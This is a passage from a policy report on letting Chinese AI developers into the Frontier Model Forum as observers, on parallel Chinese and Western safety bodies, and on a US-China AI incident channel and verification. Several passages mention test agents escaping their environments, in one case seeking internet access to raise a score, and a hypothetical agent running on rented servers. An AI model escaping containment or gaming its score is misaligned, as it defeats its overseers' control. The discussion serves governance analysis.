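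That evidence is indirect. A company can reject a slowdown and still want to hear about jailbreaks, and silence may reflect caution towards Beijing as much as indifference. The invitation to New York was a chance to speak without joining or signing anything, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot seems to have taken it. Z.ai has done more than either, by signing in Seoul and answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. But of the three, it is the one that the Entity List would exclude from most of what the Forum's members tell one another.

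## Observer status and membership for some topics only

The Frontier Model Forum could let Moonshot or Z.ai take part in only some of its work. An observer would get more information than the Forum puts on its website but less than it shares through its private channel. In February, the Forum announced a trial with non-members, which shows some willingness to share with outsiders.

### What the members would have to settle

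The hardest choice is how to limit an observer's access. The members could limit it by purpose, so that observers see whatever the Forum means to publish. They could limit it by subject, so that a company sees everything about accidents and nothing about biology. Or they could limit it by time, releasing each warning to observers a month after the members got it. Limiting access by purpose is the easiest to apply, because whoever writes a paper usually knows whether it is for publication. Limiting it by time is the riskiest, since a jailbreak can still work after a month. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends deciding at the outset who needs which information. It warns that under a vague mandate, some participants can get too many useless reports while others never get the warning they need.

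The members also have to decide what observers provide in return, which could be nothing, answers to members' questions, or a fixed number of reports a year. A fee would keep out applicants who are merely curious, but a high fee would also keep out a small developer with a dangerous model. Observers without a vote could still have the right to comment on drafts, and a good comment can change a text as much as a vote can. The members need to set rules for when an observer becomes a member, when it loses its place, and who decides.

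### How other bodies have done it

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 to look after open-source standards for AI agents. It isn't a safety body, but five of the Forum's six members, all except Meta, are among its eight founders. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page sets out four tiers, with these fees for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

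| Tier | Fee | Governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (full, limit of eight) | $350,000 | a guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | may stand for a seat that the tier shares |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of staff | no seat |
| Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | free | no seat and no vote |

*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that each Platinum member has a representative on the technical committee, which meets every two weeks, and that anyone may watch its meetings or the recordings. Members of every tier can join the seven working groups, on subjects such as security and identity, but only Platinum and Gold members chair them.

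Chinese companies have accepted membership below the top tier of the Agentic AI Foundation. Huawei joined as a Gold member in February 2026, although it is on the US Entity List. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in August that Alibaba had joined at the same level, and Ant Group followed in October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members. An American foundation can probably admit Huawei if the foundation does its technical work in public, as this one does. Its best-known early result is MCP Apps, a standard that lets AI assistants show interactive charts and forms inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and launched it before Huawei joined, so it is evidence that American rivals can cooperate there, but not of what Chinese members add.

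China has gone further in SC 42, the AI committee run jointly by two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC. An early list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 includes China among 22 participating members. China's national standards body holds the seat, not a company, and the rules of ISO/IEC (2026) give each country one vote in joint committees. A country may choose to observe instead, and can then read the documents, comment and attend without a duty to vote. The organisations can demote a participating member that stops contributing.

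According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), an American chaired SC 42 and another managed it as of November 2024, while a Chinese convener ran one of its working groups. A Chinese editor had also taken charge of one of its technical reports. The work has continued despite political rivalry. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that more than 100 delegates, including Americans, met in Chengdu in November 2025, and that the parent committee set up a group on brain-inspired computing at China's urging. These committees draft texts for publication, so their experience supports admitting Chinese companies to the Forum's drafting work but not to its private channel.

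The closest precedent in AI safety is less encouraging. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed three tiers for the network that government testing institutes were then forming. Core members would vote and see all material, associates would join working groups and see selected material, and observers would contribute to particular projects. They suggested admitting China as an associate, or particular Chinese institutions as observers, and noted that Britain had invited Chinese officials to only some meetings of the 2023 Bletchley summit. They would have admitted AI companies only as observers, and only if the companies kept at least their public safety promises.

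The network met in San Francisco that November with ten members, not including China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but gives no details of what they heard or contributed. Three months later, China presented its own counterpart to the institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's gathering in Seoul, 20 months after San Francisco. Companies and civil society groups attended, but the network, since renamed, still had the same ten members. Attending as guests had not led to membership for China, though nobody had promised that it would.

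### One design in detail

The Forum could write rules like the following for Moonshot and any other observer. The numbers are only illustrative.

- **Meetings:** Observers attend six open sessions a year, on test methods and on the format of incident reports. The Forum fixes the subjects each January. Observers may speak and comment on drafts.
- **Papers:** They get the drafts for those sessions. They also get each warning that the members have cleared for publication, up to 14 days before it appears.
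- **Closed material:** They never see threat indicators, data on distillation, unrepaired flaws, test questions or results for unreleased models.
- **Duties:** They publish a safety framework within a year, check their own models against each warning, and send in two reports of near misses a year.
- **Money and votes:** They pay $50,000 a year and have no vote.
- **Term:** The status ends after two years unless four of the six members vote to renew it. An observer that meets the Forum's ordinary criteria can apply for full membership, and the board must give written reasons if it refuses.
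- **Breach:** If an observer appears to have leaked a warning, the executive director can stop its early notice at once. Someone from outside the member companies establishes the facts before the board votes on expulsion.

The automatic end date spares the American companies from having to expel a Chinese one in public. They could simply not renew.

The open sessions would largely fit the standards exception in American export law. The 14 days' early notice is harder to fit, because the warnings wouldn't be public yet and sending Z.ai a detailed technical version could still require a licence. Opening the observer tier to anyone who pays would make the warnings count as published, but it would also let criminals buy early notice. The Forum would do better to send a general description with no technical instructions. That would also limit the damage if the Chinese rule on reporting software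 flaws turned out to cover jailbreaks. Z.ai would then have to report the warning to the industry ministry within two days, so the ministry could have the description 12 days before it was published. The members would have repaired their models by then, but a developer outside the Forum might not have.

### What the observer would have received

These rules would have given Moonshot rather little from the four kinds of warning examined earlier.

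| Warning | What Moonshot would have received | What it would have owed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard weakness in several companies' models | a general description, 14 days early | a check of Kimi, with the result sent to the Forum before publication |
| Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 hackers | the public account, on the day | nothing |
| Escape of OpenAI's test agents | OpenAI's first disclosure on the day, later accounts 14 days early | a check of its own test environments |
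| Result of a biological misuse test | the published finding, on the day | permission to publish Kimi's results on a similar test that a member ran |

Giving observers early notice of the hacking report would have been a mistake. Anthropic blamed the Chinese state for the hacking, and two weeks' warning to a company in Beijing could have given the hackers time to cover their tracks. OpenAI's first disclosure about its agents was urgent, and nobody should delay such news by two weeks to give observers early notice. If METR had agreed to share the text of its later investigation early, Moonshot would have had it 22 days after OpenAI's disclosure instead of 36.

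The biological result raises a different problem. With two weeks' notice of a new model's safety report, Moonshot would learn the launch date, which competitors have good legal reasons not to discuss.

Early notice would have helped with two of the four, by two weeks each. Reports of near misses are the best reason to admit a Chinese developer, but observers would still see few of them because companies seldom clear them for publication. The Forum could change that by publishing them without names. NASA has done this for American aviation since the 1970s. It collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, removes the identifying details and puts them in a public database. A report's source is harder to hide among six companies than among thousands of pilots, but including reports from observers would make it harder to guess.

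### A full voice on one subject

Membership for some topics could give a Chinese developer direct access to reports of near misses. For example, the Forum could set up an 18-month group on agents that escape from test environments. Moonshot would have one vote on the group's guidance and would read the unpublished reports that members exchange, but it would have no rights in any other field. Adan and colleagues recommended time-limited projects like this to try out Chinese research institutions and AI companies, because a failed collaboration would end with the project and would help the members decide whom to invite next.

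The subjects are hard to separate, however. A full report on OpenAI's escaped agents would describe both an accident and an ability to attack computers, so OpenAI would have to split it. The group would learn that the agents had looked for a way onto the internet to raise their score, but only the makers of the faulty software would learn which flaw the agents had used. When in doubt, the sender would probably withhold the whole report from the group.

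Membership for one topic would give a Chinese developer more than observer status would, but it would also be riskier for the other members. They would be confiding unpublished mistakes to a competitor, so they might become less candid, as opponents fear they would under full membership, though only in that field. Z.ai's place on the Entity List would keep it out of most of these exchanges, but it could still be an observer.

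### Objections to the middle way

Critics can argue that even an observer learns a good deal. It sees who comes to the sessions, and if the members suddenly schedule one on a new kind of biological test, it can infer that somebody's model did something worrying. Setting the topics in January removes most of that signal, and urgent matters would go to closed meetings. Speakers' names are harder to protect. An intelligence service would like to know which Google engineers test whether models can help with weapons, and it would learn this from a list of speakers. Many of these engineers already publish papers under their own names, and companies could send other people in place of those who don't.

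An observer with no duties would be a free rider. The duties in the worked design partly address this, and free-riding does little harm when the shared material is low-risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each old member ended up 1 point worse off if letting the newcomer read a warning did 0.3 points of harm. A description that everyone can read two weeks later might do a tenth of that harm, which would leave each old member 1.7 points better off. Even if the observer sent nothing, the loss would be small. Members might object more to the observer using its status for publicity. The AAIF offers members of every tier recognition on its website. The Forum would have to forbid observers to use their status in marketing, or DeepSeek could pay $50,000 a year for the good reputation that opponents worry about.

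Chinese companies may also refuse second-class status. Chinese diplomats already object to closed groups, and China votes as an equal in SC 42. Adan and colleagues foresaw that countries and companies might resent a formal rank lower than they had expected. The AAIF's Gold tier suggests that the rank matters less than who else holds it. Alibaba joined at that level with Visa and Wells Fargo, and no company could buy a higher place because all eight were taken. If the Forum's only observers were DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the tier would look like a way to keep Chinese companies waiting. If xAI and Mistral were also observers, on the same terms and because they too lacked a record the members could accept, a refusal would be harder to justify in Beijing.

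### Which disputes this would ease

Observer status would make the dispute over qualifications much easier to settle. Z.ai could join without a safety framework and have a year to publish one. Its reports and repairs would give the members a record to judge by. They would still not know whether Z.ai would hold back the weights of a dangerous model, since attending sessions doesn't test that.

Dangerous material would stay closed to observers, so the dispute over information would be milder, but observers would also gain little. American export law would be a smaller obstacle, and even Z.ai could take part in the drafting. Competition law and Chinese law would apply as before, though an observer would have much less to hand over if the Chinese state asked.

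Observer status would leave the dispute over authority almost unchanged. Without a vote, a Chinese company could not block a warning about Chinese hackers, so members would have less reason to ask how independent the company was. But American companies would still decide the final text, and they could present it as the result of consultation with Chinese developers even if they had rejected every Chinese comment. This matters little for the Forum's voluntary practices but would matter more in SAFA. If SAFA could penalise companies and held observers to the same rules as members, a Chinese observer could be penalised under rules it had no vote on.

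## Separate Chinese and Western tracks, and the links between them

A Chinese developer that can't join the Frontier Model Forum, or won't accept a lower rank in it, can still work on safety with its competitors at home. The Chinese developers and the Forum could then exchange some of what they learn. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for governments and scholars, called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share some warnings and testing methods. Sheehan thinks that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

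For companies, such an arrangement would need a Chinese body with a role similar to the Forum's, and a way to send warnings that the other side would believe.

### Chinese counterparts to the Forum

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) gathered the 17 signatures on China's safety commitments of December 2024. Several ministries guided its founding in 2017, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs its secretariat. Its hundreds of member companies and institutes include large developers, so it already has many of the people a Chinese version of the Forum would need. But most members don't build frontier models, and a group that large could hardly keep a jailbreak confidential. Members would also have to assume that the ministry could read whatever they sent in, through CAICT. The alliance has not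 announced a private exchange like the Forum's.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has better international connections. Its backers launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which made the subject respectable at home. Once Britain and the United States had institutes, the group built a body that could talk to them.

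CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and didn't test models itself. Some of its members did, though the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues suspected that the government backed CnAISDA more to gain a place in international talks than because it feared a catastrophe. Its members are universities and research institutes, so DeepSeek and Moonshot don't belong to it.

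In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets the red lines that the December 2024 commitments lacked. Models in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring, models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend development or deployment of models in the red zone. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and reported that none had reached the red zone, although it could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them on biology and chemistry. The framework is voluntary. Z.ai would probably meet the Forum's demand for published guidelines if it adopted the framework and added its own procedures.

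The national cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version of the government's guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The first version called on officials to help developers and service providers set up a system for reporting and sharing information about flaws, threats and incidents. If built, the system might collect much of the same information as the Forum, but officials would run it.

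| Possible counterpart | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AIIA | many of the developers, and experience of drafting common promises | a small frontier group, a confidential exchange, distance from the ministry |
| CnAISDA | contacts abroad and respected scientists | commercial developers, testing of its own |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | risk thresholds, tests, introductions to Western laboratories | authority over other developers |
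| Government regulators | power to make companies report | the standing of a fellow company |

The AIIA is the most plausible counterpart to the Forum if it creates a group of six to eight frontier developers with a similar agreement. CAICT runs the AIIA's secretariat and belongs to CnAISDA, so it could connect that group to CnAISDA. The group would still need official permission to send anything abroad.

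### Talks that governments do not run

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, which mediates in armed conflicts, arranged the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the Western companies were talking mostly to scholars. Google DeepMind heard about the discussions but did not attend.

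Politico reported on 18 November 2026 that a delegation from Concordia AI had visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October. The delegation briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of the Politico report. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

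Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. DeepSeek, Moonshot or the Chinese government would have to answer those questions. Concordia can describe what Chinese developers think, but it can't make promises for them. It could probably help most by introducing people, so that an engineer at OpenAI knows whom to call in Beijing when something goes wrong.

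### The governments' channel

Chinese and American officials met in Switzerland in 2024, after Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to talks on AI. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees as saying that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

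Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue at their May summit in Beijing but did not formalise it then, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted the dialogue among the summit's most important results. Bessent said on 20 September that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set one up, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also announced a regular dialogue, with its next session due by November.

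The Chinese foreign ministry described the deal in similar terms, but the announcements left its working details open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. By mid-November the mechanism was not yet working, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA, and officials were relying mostly on direct contact between senior people.

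Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods. Afterwards, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side had announced a major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nothing the two governments announced in Shenzhen indicated that the incident channel had started operating.

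The proposal also gives companies no clear role. In September, The Straits Times listed the lack of private-sector involvement among its weaknesses. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offers a remedy in the form of a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. It takes the format from an arrangement that the two countries' armed forces use to discuss safety at sea. Moonshot and OpenAI could then meet in a subgroup without either joining the other's industry body, though their governments would also take part.

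Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's modest results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. Sheehan warns, consistent with the experience of 2024, that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want to trade safety measures for looser chip controls.

### Why either side would believe a report

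A recipient can check some warnings without trusting the sender. If Moonshot reports a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, OpenAI can try it on its own model that afternoon. If Moonshot reports that an agent escaped through a certain kind of gap, OpenAI can look for the same gap in its test environments. A false alarm takes up some hours of the recipient's engineers' time. But a rival who sent many could waste a lot of that time and learn from the replies what the recipient was worried about.

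Reassurances are much harder to check than warnings. OpenAI cannot easily test a statement that Moonshot has stopped a training run, found no dangerous ability in a new model or had no incidents this year. Two tracks that exchange only warnings need little trust to start, but an agreed delay or a common limit would need verification.

On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation and starts by turning broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "Our model is safe" is too vague to check, but an outsider could check "The model we released on 3 March solved fewer than 20 of these 100 cyberattack tasks" by repeating the test.

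Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. For the claim about the 100 tasks, oversight could mean that evaluators whom both sides accept run the test themselves. A proof could use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. If Moonshot registered the fingerprint when it tested the model, nobody could secretly swap in another model later, because changing even one weight would change the code. Infrastructure-based verification could use records from the chips or data centres, which might show whether Moonshot kept training after it promised to stop.

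Open weights make part of this easy, since anyone can calculate a Kimi model's fingerprint and repeat the test. But published weights don't reveal which models a company has trained and not released, and those matter most for a slowdown.

The paper cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, along with the involvement of public authorities and industry. Politics can also end technical cooperation that is going well. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on tracking nuclear material, and they held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon designs. The quarrel over distillation could also end joint work on AI.

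Sheehan sets a lower standard for talks between governments. He argues that officials need not believe each other's promises, because a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This gives them some basis for predicting what the other side will do, which may be enough for deciding whether to take a warning seriously, but not for a company deciding whether to stop a training run.

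### One warning from Moonshot to OpenAI

Suppose that in spring 2027 an agent Moonshot is training escapes its test environment through an unknown flaw in a common software package that OpenAI also uses. It runs on rented servers in Singapore for an hour before engineers stop it. If the official channel is open by then, a warning to OpenAI has to pass through five steps.

1. **Moonshot decides that this is worth reporting.** Its engineers have closed the gap and nobody has been hurt. Managers may prefer to keep quiet, especially if they fear that regulators will delay the next model.
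2. **The report reaches the right officials in Beijing.** The American consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a column for Project Syndicate, describe how China divides oversight among its internet regulator, industry ministry, planning commission, science ministry and other bodies. Moonshot might tell one of them, which might not tell the others.
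3. **Beijing decides to send it.** Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. One hour on some servers in Singapore may not qualify. A worse incident would bring a different danger. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, fears that Beijing would close the door, as it did with Covid-19, instead of sharing what had happened.
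4. **Someone in Washington understands it.** CAISI has the technical staff, but Lee and Hedlin put its budget at only $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. If the message goes to a diplomat or to Bessent's office instead, it may wait there until somebody asks an engineer.
5. **OpenAI hears about it.** No federal law sets out how the government should pass such a warning to companies. Officials may also classify the message because it came from China, and then only staff with a security clearance could read it.

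If each step has an 80% chance of success, which is generous for a channel that was not working in November, the warning gets through 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Adding a private route might help. Moonshot could tell Concordia or CAICT, which could tell the Frontier Model Forum, which could tell its members. Both routes depend on the first step, after which the official route has four steps left (a 41% chance) and the private one has three (51%). The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.59 × 0.49, or 71%. Including the 80% chance of the first step, the warning gets through 57% of the time. The percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the two routes fail independently, which they would not if Beijing ordered Moonshot to say nothing.

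If Moonshot used the private route, it would also have to obey the Chinese ban on telling organisations abroad about undisclosed software flaws. It could report the flaw to the maker of the package, even a foreign one, but could not describe it to OpenAI. It could probably tell OpenAI in general terms that an agent had escaped while installing ordinary software, and that other developers should watch for this. OpenAI would then know to look at software installation, and the maker would have time to repair the package. If OpenAI wanted to reply with detailed technical questions, its lawyers would first have to check the American export rules.

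OpenAI could get the same warning to Moonshot more easily by publishing it. A Chinese developer could also publish its warning and avoid nearly all five steps, but that is a lot to ask of a company when the incident is embarrassing and its government may not want the world to know.

### Two sets of rules

Critics of separate tracks worry that each side will build its own tests, certificates and laws until neither accepts the other's. This could happen because industry rules in China can become law, as the alliance's recommendations on algorithms and deepfakes did. Other countries would be affected too. Schaefer estimates that about 70% of the models on Hugging Face that developers have adapted from existing ones now start from a Chinese base model. A company in Brazil or Kenya that builds on Qwen relies on Chinese developers' judgment of what is safe enough.

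However, admitting Moonshot to the Forum would not prevent this. Moonshot would still have to register its chatbots with Chinese regulators and meet their requirements on political content, so it would work under two sets of rules whether or not it had a seat. Some of the difference is also desirable, because separate rules keep Chinese censorship out of Western developers' safety standards.

The two sides have so far borrowed from each other's approaches to severe risks without sharing a common body. Examples include the Chinese commitments of 2024 and the Shanghai framework, which uses red lines and treats loss of control as a danger. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without formal international institutions. But these similarities are on paper, and companies have not yet had to give anything up for them.

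Common measurements matter more than common limits. Suppose SAFA and the Chinese alliance use the same 100 cyberattack tasks, but SAFA requires extra safeguards for models that solve at least 60 and the alliance for models that solve at least 80. A model that solves 70 would need the safeguards under SAFA's rule but not under the alliance's. A customer in Jakarta can see the disagreement and decide which limit to apply. If each body writes its own secret tasks, the customer can't tell from a Chinese score of 70 how the model would do on SAFA's test. The bodies would still need some private tasks, because developers could train their models on published ones. They could test a sample of models on both bodies' private tasks and publish how the scores compare.

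China's experience with mobile phones suggests that separate standards can merge. China backed its own standard for third-generation networks, which China Mobile put into service in 2009 while most of the world used others. About a decade later, Chinese and Western companies were writing one global standard for the fifth generation together. But AI developers lack the incentive that phone companies had, because stricter tests don't bring in customers the way compatibility did. The two sides would find it easier to agree on definitions of an incident and formats for test results before SAFA issues its first certificates, because after that auditors, customers and perhaps courts would depend on the definitions and formats already in use.
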